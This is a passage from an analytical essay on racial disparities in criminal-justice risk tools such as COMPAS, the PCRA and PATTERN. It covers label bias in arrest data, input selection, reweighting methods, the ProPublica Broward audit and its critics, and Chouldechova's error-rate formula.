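Skeem and Lowenkamp reject Harcourt's description of criminal history as a proxy for race. Under their strict definition, it would be a proxy only if race itself were the better predictor. In their data, later arrest for violence had a correlation of 0.21 with criminal history and 0.05 with race. They instead call criminal history a mediator, a variable that links race to rearrest, and estimate that it accounts for 76% of the association between race and violent arrest.

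A court cannot tell from this distinction whether the input is fair. In the original Northside example, neighbourhood predicts rearrest better than race does and accounts for the whole association between race and rearrest. Under the strict definition, neighbourhood would be a mediator rather than a proxy, even though the two groups offend at the same rate.

### Whether arrests are a fair measure of crime

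The PCRA's racial gap may reflect behaviour or policing, depending on how well arrests measure crime. Skeem and Lowenkamp argue that arrests for violence are a valid measure, because police have less discretion over them than over arrests for drug use or public disorder. They cite surveys in which about 60% of robbery victims say their attacker was Black, which is close to the share in arrest records. Confidential self-reports of serious violence also show racial differences similar to those in official records.

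Skeem and Lowenkamp give two more reasons to doubt that the PCRA merely uses biased records to predict biased arrests. Its items on work, drugs and attitudes help predict violent arrest even after accounting for criminal history, and other risk tools predict self-reported offending. Lowenkamp worked for the federal court office that developed the PCRA, but the evidence from victims comes from independent surveys.

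The defence is persuasive for violent crime but much weaker for other crimes. In the PCRA sample, 27% of people had a new arrest of any kind and 7% had one for violence, so about three-quarters of those rearrested had no new arrest for violence. Many tools, including the PSA's new-arrest scale, predict arrests of any kind.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, are more sceptical of arrest data. They write that no reliable figures exist on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. They dismiss the victim surveys too quickly, at least for robbery. They also conclude, using methods designed to separate cause from correlation, that models such as COMPAS amplify the racial bias in their training data.

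They make a stronger point that reducing a racial gap may not make a tool worse at predicting offending. Critics often object that it makes the tool less accurate, but they measure accuracy against the same arrest records. In the Northside example, a developer who removed neighbourhood and gave everyone a score of 25% would predict rearrest less well but offending better, because the new scores would rank the residents of both neighbourhoods equally. Without better evidence on who offends, it is hard to establish how often this happens with real tools.

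Developers can also change the label, as is planned for PATTERN, the federal prison tool, which would move from rearrest to reconviction. This removes arrests that lead to no conviction but doesn't add offences that police never discovered. In the example, a conviction label would still make Northside look more dangerous if courts convicted the same share of arrested people from each neighbourhood.

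### Age, work, housing and family

Age contributes to racial gaps, even though policing doesn't distort a date of birth the way it can distort an arrest record. In Yang and Dobbie's New York City data, the Black men released before trial were 31 on average, and the white men were 34. A tool that adds points for youth will give more of them to Black defendants, even if youth predicts rearrest equally well in both groups.

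Employment and education predicted arrest about equally well for Black and white people on the PCRA. Both can also change. Skeem and Lowenkamp report that 79% of high-risk people were unemployed at their first assessment and 49% at their second. Employment is therefore more useful for planning support than a past conviction, which can't change, but someone who can't find work because of discrimination will still get a higher score for being unemployed.

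The PCRA's social-network items, which cover family problems, being unmarried and lacking social support, barely affected the gap in average scores but predicted new arrests less well for Black people. Skeem and Lowenkamp suggest that being unmarried may be more common among Black people and therefore a weaker sign of trouble.

There is less evidence on housing. Yang and Dobbie list housing, family, education and employment among the COMPAS inputs likely to be correlated with race. The PCRA's family items are a reason to measure each input's effect on the gap before assuming that it widens it.

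Designers have been inconsistent about excluding inputs that can stand in for race. Yang and Dobbie compared eight tools used in policing, bail hearings, sentencing and parole decisions. All eight used criminal history and left out race. The PSA omits employment and education, COMPAS uses both, and Virginia's pretrial tool uses only employment. The US Parole Commission removed employment, education, housing and family from its points score because it considered them "heavily correlated with race" and their use "unjust". It kept past convictions and incarcerations, which are also correlated with race.

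### Removing an input

The strictest response is to remove every input correlated with race. To test whether this was practical, Yang and Dobbie used records of 264,379 New York cases involving Black or white men released before trial between 2008 and 2013. They chose inputs similar to the PSA's and added some, such as average income in the county of arrest. Every input they checked was correlated with race, so the strict rule would have left the developer with no inputs. For example, Black defendants had an average of 2.3 prior misdemeanour convictions and 1.9 missed court dates, compared with 1.1 and 0.9 for white defendants.

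Removing only some inputs is more realistic, but the choice should depend on how much each one widens the racial gap and how much it improves predictions. In Broward, neighbourhood widened the gap and barely improved predictions, so there was little reason to keep it. Criminal record also widened the gap but was among the best predictors.

Skeem and Lowenkamp warn that removing unpopular inputs such as employment could backfire by making a tool more dependent on criminal history. Their figures only partly support this. Relative to the spread of scores, the racial gap in criminal history was the same size as the gap in the full PCRA. A tool based only on criminal history would probably predict less well, but its racial gap would not necessarily be wider.

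Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that adding an input can make a model worse when the label is biased, contrary to the usual machine-learning advice to include everything that might help because an algorithm can ignore an input that doesn't. Suppose a developer wants to predict offending but has to train the model on rearrest. The developer should leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is associated with more rearrest but less offending, or the reverse.

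Neighbourhood and criminal record can easily stand in for race. For example, a Northside resident and a Southside resident might each have three past arrests. If police make an arrest for 75% of offences in Northside and 50% in Southside, the Northside resident has probably committed about four offences and the Southside resident about six. If past behaviour is a guide to future behaviour, the Southside resident is more likely to offend again. But heavier policing may still make the Northside resident more likely to be rearrested. A model trained on rearrest would then add points for living in Northside, which would penalise the person who had offended less.

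In mathematical terms, let *Y* be offending, *Y′* rearrest, *Z* the extra input and *X* all the other inputs. The simpler condition in the paper applies when the prediction is a straight-line function of *Z*:

*if Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs, leaving out Z reduces the average squared error in predicting Y*

Cov(Y, Z | X) is positive if offending tends to rise with *Z* among people with the same *X*, and negative if it tends to fall. The developer can calculate the association between *Z* and rearrest from court data, but needs an assumption to estimate its association with offending, because nobody has a full record of who offended.

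Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show how much depends on that assumption. They used 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county to train two models of rearrest. Both used age and the number of past arrests, and one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since they couldn't observe offending, they simulated it many times, varying the effect of the district on a person's chance of offending.

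When the researchers assumed that people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others with the same age and record, the shorter model ranked people better. The longer model did better when they assumed that those people were sufficiently more likely to offend. The study shows that good predictions of rearrest are not enough to justify including neighbourhood, but it doesn't establish that real courts should leave it out.

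A health-care example is a more direct test because the data included a measure of the outcome the researchers cared about. Some health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs, although cost is a poor measure of need for people who have trouble getting treatment. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained one model to predict costs from 150 inputs and another to predict them from 128, leaving out past costs and demographic data. The smaller model identified more patients who went on to have at least three chronic illnesses, and it selected more Black patients. The data were a synthetic version of real records, made to protect privacy.

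These results give some support to points-based scores with few inputs, but for a different reason than Rudin's. If the label is biased, adding an input can make a score both less accurate at predicting offending and more unequal.

### Fitting with race, then scoring without it

Yang and Dobbie propose keeping the inputs and correcting their weights. Their first method has two steps:

1. Fit the model with race as an input, so that the other weights reflect differences among people of the same race.
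2. Calculate each person's score as if everyone had the same value for race, the average for the whole population.

Two people who differ only in race then get the same score. The second method fits the model only on white defendants and applies the resulting weights to everyone. Its appeal is that white people's arrest records may be less distorted by biased policing.

They illustrate both methods with 50 invented Black defendants and 50 invented white defendants. A criminal record is the only input apart from race, and 80% of the Black group and 30% of the white group have one. The outcome is whether a defendant misses court.

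| Method | Added risk for a criminal record, in percentage points | Average risk, Black defendants | Average risk, white defendants | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use race as an input | 54.1 | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| Leave race out | 70.7 | 67% | 32% | 35 |
| Fit with race, then use the average | 54.1 | 64% | 37% | 27 |
| Fit on white defendants only | 66.6 | 53% | 20% | 33 |

Leaving race out of the model inflates the weight on a criminal record by 16.6 points. The first method removes that inflation and cuts the gap from 35 points to 27. Fitting the model on white defendants hardly changes the gap, but it lowers the risk estimates for both groups. A court that detained everyone above a fixed level of risk might therefore detain fewer people.

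In the New York data, the inflation was much smaller. Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court than white defendants with the same recorded inputs. When Yang and Dobbie left race out, the reduction in risk for being ten years older grew from 2.6 to 2.8 points, and the reduction for a drink-driving charge grew from 6.4 to 7.2. The weights on past convictions changed by at most about 0.2 points per conviction.

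With such small changes in the weights, most of the racial gap in average scores would probably remain. Yang and Dobbie still report that both methods would substantially reduce the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms. Small changes can move people across a cut-off, and lower estimates overall could also reduce detention. Their results are predictions, because they knew of no court that used either method when they wrote.

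Neither method always corrects for a biased label. In the second version of the Northside example, both methods reduce Northside's weight from 13 to 10. A six-point gap between the groups remains, although they offend at the same rate. Fitting the model on white defendants doesn't remove the bias because police also catch a larger share of white offenders in Northside than in Southside.

Both methods can produce an ordinary sheet of factors and points, with no entry for race, that a defendant could read and add up by hand. The statistical work would affect only the number of points for each factor.

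### The legal obstacle to using race as a correction

The US Constitution's Equal Protection Clause limits how governments may treat people differently by race. Yang and Dobbie wrote in 2020 that most lawyers assume using race in a risk tool would be constitutionally suspect, though no court had then settled the question. Developers therefore avoid using race at all, even to correct the weights on other inputs.

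Yang and Dobbie argue that this is a mistake. They read the Constitution as forbidding different treatment of individuals because of race, and their methods give the same score to people who differ only in race. The developer uses race to set the weights, but nobody needs to know a defendant's race to calculate the score. Other scholars have compared this approach with auditing a hiring system for discrimination, which the law already accepts.

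A court could disagree. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 1995 that judges must apply the strictest scrutiny to all racial classifications, and a developer who fits a model with race has classified every person in the data by race. Fitting the model only on white people may be harder to defend, because the developer then uses race to choose whose records to include. The same objection could apply if an American agency compared racial groups using the search for smaller gaps that Singh and Castillo tried in Catalonia.

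New York's 2019 bail reform requires pretrial tools to be public, validated and free of racial bias. An agency there may therefore be legally required to remove bias but worry that the most direct way to do so is unconstitutional. Dropping an input avoids that conflict because neither the finished model nor the fitting process has to use race. The agency would still need data on race to find out which inputs widen the gap.

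### What a readable score shows about its inputs

Anyone can see on the PSA's scoring sheet that a pending charge counts for three points. But the sheet doesn't show how many Black and white defendants have a pending charge, and without that information a reader can't tell how much the input adds to the racial gap. For a yes-or-no factor, the calculation is

*contribution to the gap in average points = points × (share of Black defendants with the factor − share of white defendants with the factor)*

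If 30% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants in a county had a pending charge, and a pending charge added three points to a score, that factor would add 3 × 0.10, or 0.3 points, to the gap between the groups' average scores. A one-point factor would add 0.4 points if the shares were 70% and 30%. The factor with the largest weight therefore may not be the largest source of disparity, and the largest source can differ between counties that use the same scoring sheet.

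The PCRA and COMPAS studies show the practical advantage of a readable formula. Skeem and Lowenkamp had the PCRA's items and each person's race, so they could calculate exactly how much each item contributed to the racial gap in scores. Jabri did not have the COMPAS formula and had to estimate the role of neighbourhood with regressions that explained about 64% of the variation in scores. He could not separate the effect of a defendant's address from the effect of the defendant's answers about friends and drugs.

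A county with a readable tool could repeat Skeem and Lowenkamp's calculation whenever it updated its records, if it recorded race reliably. But even complete court records would not show whether people with long arrest histories had offended more or had lived where police made more arrests. To find out, the county would need evidence from outside the courts, such as victim surveys.

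## Audits of COMPAS in Broward County

Outsiders can audit a secret formula if they have the scores, each person's race and a record of who was later arrested. The best-known such audit is ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which concluded that the software was biased against Black people. Northpointe and several researchers tested the same data and disagreed. The two sides were mostly measuring different things, and a short equation shows that no imperfect tool could have met both standards while the two groups had different arrest rates.

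The article opens with two petty thefts. An 18-year-old Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and a 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery had shoplifted $86 worth of tools. COMPAS scored her risk of reoffending at 8 and his at 3. Two years later she had no new charges, while he was serving an eight-year sentence for stealing from a warehouse. Any imperfect tool will produce some pairs like this, so the reporters needed outcomes from thousands of cases.

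### Matching scores with arrests

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters chose Broward because it is large, uses COMPAS before trial and is in a state with strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. They dropped scores from probation, parole and other stages, which left 11,757 people scored before trial.

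To find out whether defendants reoffended, ProPublica's reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the COMPAS scores by name and date of birth. They found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but left out traffic tickets, arrests for failing to appear in court and charges for crimes that predated the score.

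Calculating error rates requires a yes-or-no prediction, but COMPAS has three risk levels. ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as predictions of a new arrest, because Northpointe's guide says supervision agencies are more interested in these scores than in low ones. The counts below are ProPublica's.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
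| Medium or high score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. The score for violent crime had a similar pattern, with false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. It also predicted poorly for both groups, since only about a fifth of the people with a medium or high score were later arrested for a violent crime.

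ProPublica then used a regression to compare Black and white defendants of the same sex and similar age, criminal record and current charge who had the same reoffending outcome over the next two years. Black defendants were still 45% more likely to have a medium or high score for general reoffending, and 77% more likely to have a medium or high score for violent reoffending.

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) identified a flaw in ProPublica's sample. The records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica kept these people if they had a new arrest but removed them if they did not. This made the base rates and positive predictive values too high. It shouldn't affect the false positive rate, which uses only people without a new arrest, and it would change the false negative rate only if the extra people it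 kept had unusual scores.

### The replies

Northpointe responded that its scores were about equally reliable for Black and white defendants. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to be rearrested, and ProPublica's own table supports Northpointe on that question. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again.

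Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, tested calibration on 5,278 of the same defendants. They found these rearrest rates at each risk level:

| COMPAS level | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

The COMPAS score's AUC was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. Flores and colleagues also ran a version of the standard regression check for predictive bias. Among people of the same age and sex, the odds of rearrest were 1.45 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Once the regression included the COMPAS score, the ratio fell to 1.09, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The slope relating the score to rearrest was about the same for both groups.

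There is therefore good evidence that COMPAS was roughly calibrated, at least for rearrest. The remaining differences in the table suggest that COMPAS slightly understated Black defendants' chance of rearrest relative to white defendants'. But label bias could produce the same pattern even if the scores overstated Black defendants' offending.

Flores and colleagues made several other objections, with mixed success. They were right that a higher average score for one group is not in itself predictive bias. They also fairly criticised ProPublica for concluding that the score worked differently by race from a result that, in a sample of more than 10,000 people, narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

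Their objection to the sample is less clearly a criticism of ProPublica. They say Northpointe designed the two reoffending scales for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. But Broward County was using the scales to score defendants awaiting trial, so the objection applies at least as much to the county.

They also objected to counting medium scores as high. When they counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between the two rates grew from about two to almost three. ProPublica had found rates of 16% and 5% with the same cut-off.

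### Why both sides could be right

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed how the two sets of results are compatible. In the formulas below, FPR is the false positive rate, FNR the false negative rate and PPV the positive predictive value.

Take a group of *N* people, of whom a share *p* have a new arrest. The tool misses a share FNR of those people and correctly rates the rest as high risk:

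*correct high ratings = (1 − FNR) × p × N*

If the PPV is 60%, there are 40 wrong high ratings for every 60 correct ones. In general there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones for each correct one, so

*wrong high ratings = (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR) × p × N*

All the wrong high ratings belong to people who had no new arrest, and there are (1 − p) × N of those. Dividing by that number gives the false positive rate:

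*FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)*

The formula doesn't depend on how the tool works, so it applies equally to a black box, a points score and a judge's guesses. With the unrounded Broward figures it gives

*Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448*

*White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235*

The first number in each line depends only on the base rate. If COMPAS had the same PPV and FNR for both groups, the other two numbers would have matched, and the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.059 / 0.649, or 1.63, times the rate for white defendants. Equal false positive rates would require the PPV or the FNR to differ between the groups, unless the base rates were equal or the tool never wrongly rated anyone as high risk.

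The actual ratio of false positive rates was larger, at 1.91. COMPAS missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who were rearrested than of their white counterparts, which multiplied the ratio by 1.38. Its slightly higher PPV for Black defendants multiplied it by 0.85. The formula proves that some inequality was unavoidable, but not that it had to take this form or be this large.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a parallel theorem about scores at around the same time. If a score is calibrated, the average score of people who have the outcome and the average score of people who don't cannot both be the same in two groups, unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

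The invented tool described earlier illustrates the theorem if its high rating counts as a score of 60% and its low rating as 20%. Among people with no new arrest, the average score is 33% in Group A and 26% in Group B. Among people with a new arrest, it is 50% in Group A and 40% in Group B. Group A has the higher average in both cases, even though the scores are calibrated.

### The price of equal error rates

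Chouldechova calculated that if Black defendants in Broward had the same false positive rate and PPV as white defendants, the false negative rate for Black defendants would rise from 28% to about 70%. COMPAS would then give a low score to most of the Black defendants who were later rearrested.

She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the PPV differ between races. Even a small difference allows a much wider choice of error rates, and a court could create that difference by using a different cut-off for each race. But two people with the same score could then get different ratings because of their race. An American court would probably find that harder to accept than the methods Yang and Dobbie proposed, which give people who differ only in race the same score.

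Unequal false positive rates matter most when a high rating leads to a harsher penalty. In Chouldechova's simplest case, everyone with a high rating gets the longer of two penalties, and for people with no new arrest

*gap in average penalty = difference between the two penalties × difference in false positive rates*

If a medium or high score meant 30 extra days in jail, Black defendants with no later arrest would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants with no later arrest. Chouldechova calls this gap "disparate impact" but does not make the comparison with earlier decisions that Lawson and colleagues look for. The same difference in error rates would mean something different if a high rating led to help instead of punishment.

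A false positive rate can also change without any change to the tool. Suppose Broward's police arrested another 1,000 white people for minor offences, all of whom had low scores and no later arrest. The false positive rate for white defendants would drop from 23% to 14%, and the racial gap would widen, although COMPAS would score every defendant as before. A gap in false positive rates therefore can't prove on its own that the formula is biased.

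Label bias can distort both sides' figures. Chouldechova points out that, according to the FBI, American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. Some people counted as false positives in Broward must have committed crimes that police never connected to them.

Differences in criminal record explain some of the false positive gap but not all of it. Among people with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high. The remaining gap must come from something else in the COMPAS formula or from a mistake in how the regression handled age and criminal history.

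### An attempt to reconstruct the formula

Rudin and colleagues tried to find out which by working backwards from the scores. ProPublica's data included the more detailed raw score that COMPAS calculates before ranking people from 1 to 10. In the formula from Northpointe's guide, the raw score falls linearly with age and age at first arrest, and the other inputs can only raise it.

The researchers reasoned that the lowest score at each age should belong to someone arrested for the first time, with no other risk factors. The lowest points in a plot of scores against age would therefore show the effect of age alone, and they would form a straight line if the guide was right.

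They found that scores fell with age, but more slowly at older ages. Each extra year lowered the general score by 0.056 points up to about age 33, by 0.032 points between 33 and 50, and by 0.021 points after that. The violence score fell faster among the young, dropping 0.205 points a year until about age 22, but only 0.025 points a year after 48.

They then subtracted the estimated effect of age from each person's score and tried to predict the remainder. Criminal history explained little of it. Adding race reduced the typical error of their linear model only slightly, from 0.572 to 0.562 points. They suggested that COMPAS depended at most weakly on race once age and criminal history were known. In their view, ProPublica had wrongly assumed in its regression that the effect of age was linear.

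ProPublica's published regression grouped people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so this criticism doesn't quite fit it. Bands that wide could still cause a similar problem. A 26-year-old and a 44-year-old fall into the same band, although COMPAS scores them very differently, and Black defendants in the data were younger on average. Some of the 45% difference that ProPublica attributed to race may therefore come from age.

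The small improvement from adding race is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an input can noticeably change one group's scores while barely improving predictions for individuals. If race enters a linear model as a yes-or-no input, a fall in the typical error from 0.572 to 0.562 implies an average difference of at least 0.2 points between people with the same recorded age and criminal history. On the researchers' age curve, that is about the effect of being four years younger.

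Even if that difference is real, it might come from answers missing from the data. The researchers had all four items on criminal involvement and eight of the nine on violence, but none of the twelve on work and education and none of the ten on drug use. Those answers may vary by race, and a regression that omits them can attribute their effect to race.

Northpointe replied that the equation in its guide was a "clearly informal description" and that the guide was not the place to explain how the software transforms its inputs. Rudin and colleagues took this reply as a sign that their curve might be right, but the company did not confirm it or publish the formula, which would have settled the matter.

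Northpointe also told them that COMPAS counts past arrests, not charges, which they had used. When they switched to arrests, the score's relationship with criminal history became somewhat clearer. Their earlier impression that criminal history mattered little may therefore have come partly from using the wrong input. Nobody outside the company could have spotted that error from the guide.

Secrecy also made some odd scores impossible to explain. One man had a history of cocaine trafficking and felony battery but received the lowest possible risk score. A clerk might have mistyped his record, or the formula might give such offences little weight.

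The study gives another reason not to treat unequal error rates as proof of a hidden racial input. A model that used only age had error-rate gaps about as unfair as those of COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, because Black defendants in Broward were younger on average. The age model produces these gaps even though anyone could read it in full.

### New causal claims

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimated the effect of race itself by comparing COMPAS scores for Black people with scores for similar people of other races, using three methods. The first gives extra weight to under-represented people until the groups resemble each other. The second pairs similar people and discards the rest. The third, a causal forest, uses many decision trees to sort people into groups with similar characteristics and compares scores within each group.

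Black people's scores were 12% to 19% higher "with all things equal", depending on the method. According to the article, this adjusts for criminal history and socioeconomic status. But its listed variables include sex, year of birth, marital status, language, legal and custody status, and the agency that did the assessment, with no past arrests, current charge, education, employment or drug use. Two people who match on all the listed variables could have very different criminal records, and other researchers found that Black defendants in Broward had longer records on average. Differences in criminal history therefore probably explain some of the gap.

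The researchers also adjusted for each person's recommended level of supervision, which probably depends on the COMPAS score. Comparing only people with the same recommendation would hide part of any real difference in scores, so this adjustment likely shrinks the estimate. Since the other error likely inflates it, the true figure could be higher or lower.

Race is not an input to the COMPAS formula, so if the tool works as intended, two people with the same inputs get the same score, whatever their race. A study that adjusted for every input would therefore find no racial gap in scores, and any gap that remains must come from inputs the study left out. Race may still have affected those inputs, for example through policing or discrimination by employers, but the Broward County dataset can't show how.

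The researchers base their claim that standard models amplify bias on a second test. In the COMPAS data, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score. The researchers trained a logistic regression on the data, and in its predictions Black people were 2.66 times as likely as others to be rated high.

The regression learned to predict COMPAS's own ratings, not whether anyone reoffended. The original data had no information on reoffending, which the researchers acknowledge when they introduce a second dataset for a later test. The experiment therefore shows that an imitation of COMPAS exaggerated the racial difference in COMPAS ratings, but it can't show that COMPAS added bias to the arrest records Northpointe used to build it.

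Forcing a model to give yes-or-no answers can by itself cause this kind of exaggeration. Suppose COMPAS rated 60% of the people in one neighbourhood and 30% in another as high risk, and a new model predicted those ratings using only each person's neighbourhood. To match COMPAS as often as possible, the model would rate everyone in the first neighbourhood as high risk and nobody in the second. The gap between the neighbourhoods would grow from 30 percentage points to 100 without any new information about race.

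The researchers then adjusted the model so that it gave high ratings to Black people and others at similar rates. Their tables show that it did so by rating about 98% of Black people and 99% of others as low risk. Of the 262 Black people in the test who reoffended, the unadjusted model rated 107 as low risk, and the adjusted model rated 250 as low risk. Label bias may justify some of the changes, as the article argues, but a model that gives nearly everyone the same rating is of little use to a judge, however one measures crime.

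### What the scores really predict

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test of whether a tool is predicting something it shouldn't. The analyst chooses one or more permitted outcomes, such as rearrest, and one forbidden outcome, such as race. The analyst then recalibrates the tool's scores for each outcome and compares the prediction errors. The tool passes only if its errors are clearly smaller for every permitted outcome than for the forbidden one.

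When COMPAS scores in ProPublica's counts are grouped as either low or "medium or high", the AUC is 0.65 for predicting a new arrest and 0.62 for predicting that a defendant is Black rather than white. By this rough comparison, the ratings separated Black defendants from white defendants almost as well as they separated people who were rearrested from people who weren't. The comparison differs from Coston's test, which compares errors instead of rankings, and it doesn't prove that COMPAS was predicting race. Race and rearrest are correlated in these data, so any tool that predicts one will to some extent predict the other.

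Coston's test has the same difficulty with correlated outcomes, and a failure is inconclusive. In her university admissions example, the algorithm passed for gender but not for race, which leaves open whether it was really predicting race. She also applied the test to criminal-justice data to illustrate its limits. Passing would not rule out label bias either, because a tool could pass just by predicting rearrest very well. The test could also use youth as the forbidden outcome, which would be hard for COMPAS to pass because it seems to depend heavily on age.

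### Many papers, one county

*Efficiency vs. Equity* (Atkinson and Casagrande, 2026) reviews 56 studies of AI and risk assessment in the American adult justice system, all from 2015 or later. It reports that 79% concluded that AI can or does contribute to bias. The causes cited most often were historical court records and inputs that correlate strongly with race, gender or age.

The 79% figure counts conclusions, both from studies that found bias and from studies that argued it was possible. Atkinson and Casagrande themselves caution that the result relies heavily on a few real-world datasets, above all the COMPAS data from Broward. If ten papers analyse the same defendants and find the same gap in false positive rates, they confirm one another's calculations but add no evidence about other counties or tools. They also share any mistakes in the data, such as the one Barenstein found.

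The defendants in ProPublica's audit were scored before trial in 2013 and 2014. Other jurisdictions use COMPAS at different stages, and many use tools with published scoring formulas and fewer inputs. Chouldechova's formula applies to all of these tools, but each jurisdiction's base rates, error rates and calibration have to be calculated from its own records.

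## Audits of tools whose scoring is public

Public scoring has not been enough to keep racial gaps small in PATTERN, the federal prison tool. The rules for scoring prisoners are public, and Congress requires a yearly check for racial differences. In the latest check, among men who did not reoffend, Black men were about twice as likely as white men to have a medium or high rating for general reoffending. The ratio for COMPAS in Broward County was about the same.

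### PATTERN's four scores

PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) consists of four points-based scores, two for men and two for women. One score in each pair is for general reoffending and the other is for violent reoffending. General reoffending means any new arrest, apart from most traffic arrests, or any return to federal custody within three years of release.

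The scoring guide in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) lists fifteen items, but no single score uses all of them. The table applies the guide to a hypothetical prisoner.

| Item | This prisoner | General score | Violent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 24 | 35 | 20 |
| Criminal-history points | 5 | 16 | 6 |
| Education | High-school equivalency | −2 | −2 |
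| Incident reports in prison | One minor report, last month | 4 | 4 |
| Programmes completed | 3 | −6 | −2 |
| Work programmes completed | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| All other items | No points | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **46** | **25** |

For men, medium risk is 40 to 54 points on the general score and 25 to 31 on the violent score, so this man is at medium risk on both. When he turns 26, his scores will drop to 39 and 21, which are both low risk. If he instead completed eleven programmes before his birthday, his general score would be 40, which is still medium risk.

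The difference between a low and a medium rating affects how soon a prisoner can leave prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programmes. Those with a minimum or low rating on both scores earn 15 days, provided their risk has not risen over two consecutive assessments. Over 360 days of programmes, they earn 180 days of credit instead of 120.

A good rating doesn't guarantee that a prisoner's credits will be applied. BOP Reform's *Earned, Not Applied* (2026), an article on a campaigning news site, quotes a Government Accountability Office (GAO) finding that 71% of the 29,934 people who became eligible during nine months of 2024 did not have all their credits applied toward a move to a halfway house or home confinement. GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026) also found that the Bureau of Prisons lacks accurate data on who takes part in programmes.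 Completed programmes can take up to 12 points off a man's general score, so poor records could also produce wrong ratings.

### Results for men

The 2024 revalidation covered 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. PATTERN ranked them fairly well, with AUCs from 0.745 to 0.776 across the four scores and three follow-up periods. The table shows three-year results for men on the general score, some of which are calculated from the review's published counts.

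| | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high rating | 38% | 59% | 39% | 65% |
| Base rate | 43% | 50% | 42% | 72% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 23% | 41% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 23% | 39% | 25% |
| Positive predictive value | 72% | 66% | 66% | 83% |
| Reoffended, minimum rating | 12% | 7% | 7% | 12% |
| Reoffended, low rating | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% |
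| Reoffended, medium rating | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% |
| Reoffended, high rating | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% |

COMPAS had unequal error rates in Broward, but its defenders could reply that a given risk level meant about the same thing for Black and white defendants. That defence is weaker for PATTERN's general score. At every risk level, Black men reoffended less often than white men. In the reviewers' standard regression check for predictive bias, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score. Hispanic men were 4.3 points less likely and Asian men 9.3 points less likely, so the score overstated risk for all three groups relative to white men.

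PATTERN understates risk for Native American men, whereas it overstates risk for Black men. Native American men were 12.5 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white men with the same score. Among men rated minimum or low risk, 53% of Native American men reoffended, compared with 26% of white men. Yet the false positive rate was 41% for both Native American and Black men, so an auditor who compared only false positive rates would miss the difference between the two groups.

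Among men with the same violent score, Black men were 4.9 percentage points *more* likely than white men to commit a violent offence, so PATTERN understates their risk, at least as measured by arrests. Their false positive rate was still much higher, at 47% compared with 29% for white men.

These results are better evidence about PATTERN's formula than about its use in prisons. Everyone in the study left prison before the Bureau of Prisons began using the tool in January 2020, so no one had gained or lost credits because of a rating. The researchers calculated the scores afterwards from prison records.

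### How much base rates explain

Chouldechova's formula, which links error rates to base rates, helps explain the gap on the general score. With the review's counts, and with medium ratings counted as high, it gives

*white men: 0.760 × 0.396 × 0.630 = 0.190*

*Black men: 1.001 × 0.524 × 0.775 = 0.406*

If Black men had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate as white men, only the first number, which depends on the base rate, would differ, and their false positive rate would be

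*1.001 × 0.396 × 0.630 = 0.250*

On this calculation, the difference in rates of reoffending accounts for about 6 of the 22 percentage points between the two groups, so it does not make the whole of PATTERN's gap inevitable.

Correcting the predictive bias would also leave most of the gap in place. If Black men at each of the four levels had reoffended as often as white men at that level, their false positive rate would still have been about 37%, because so many more of them score above the cut-off.

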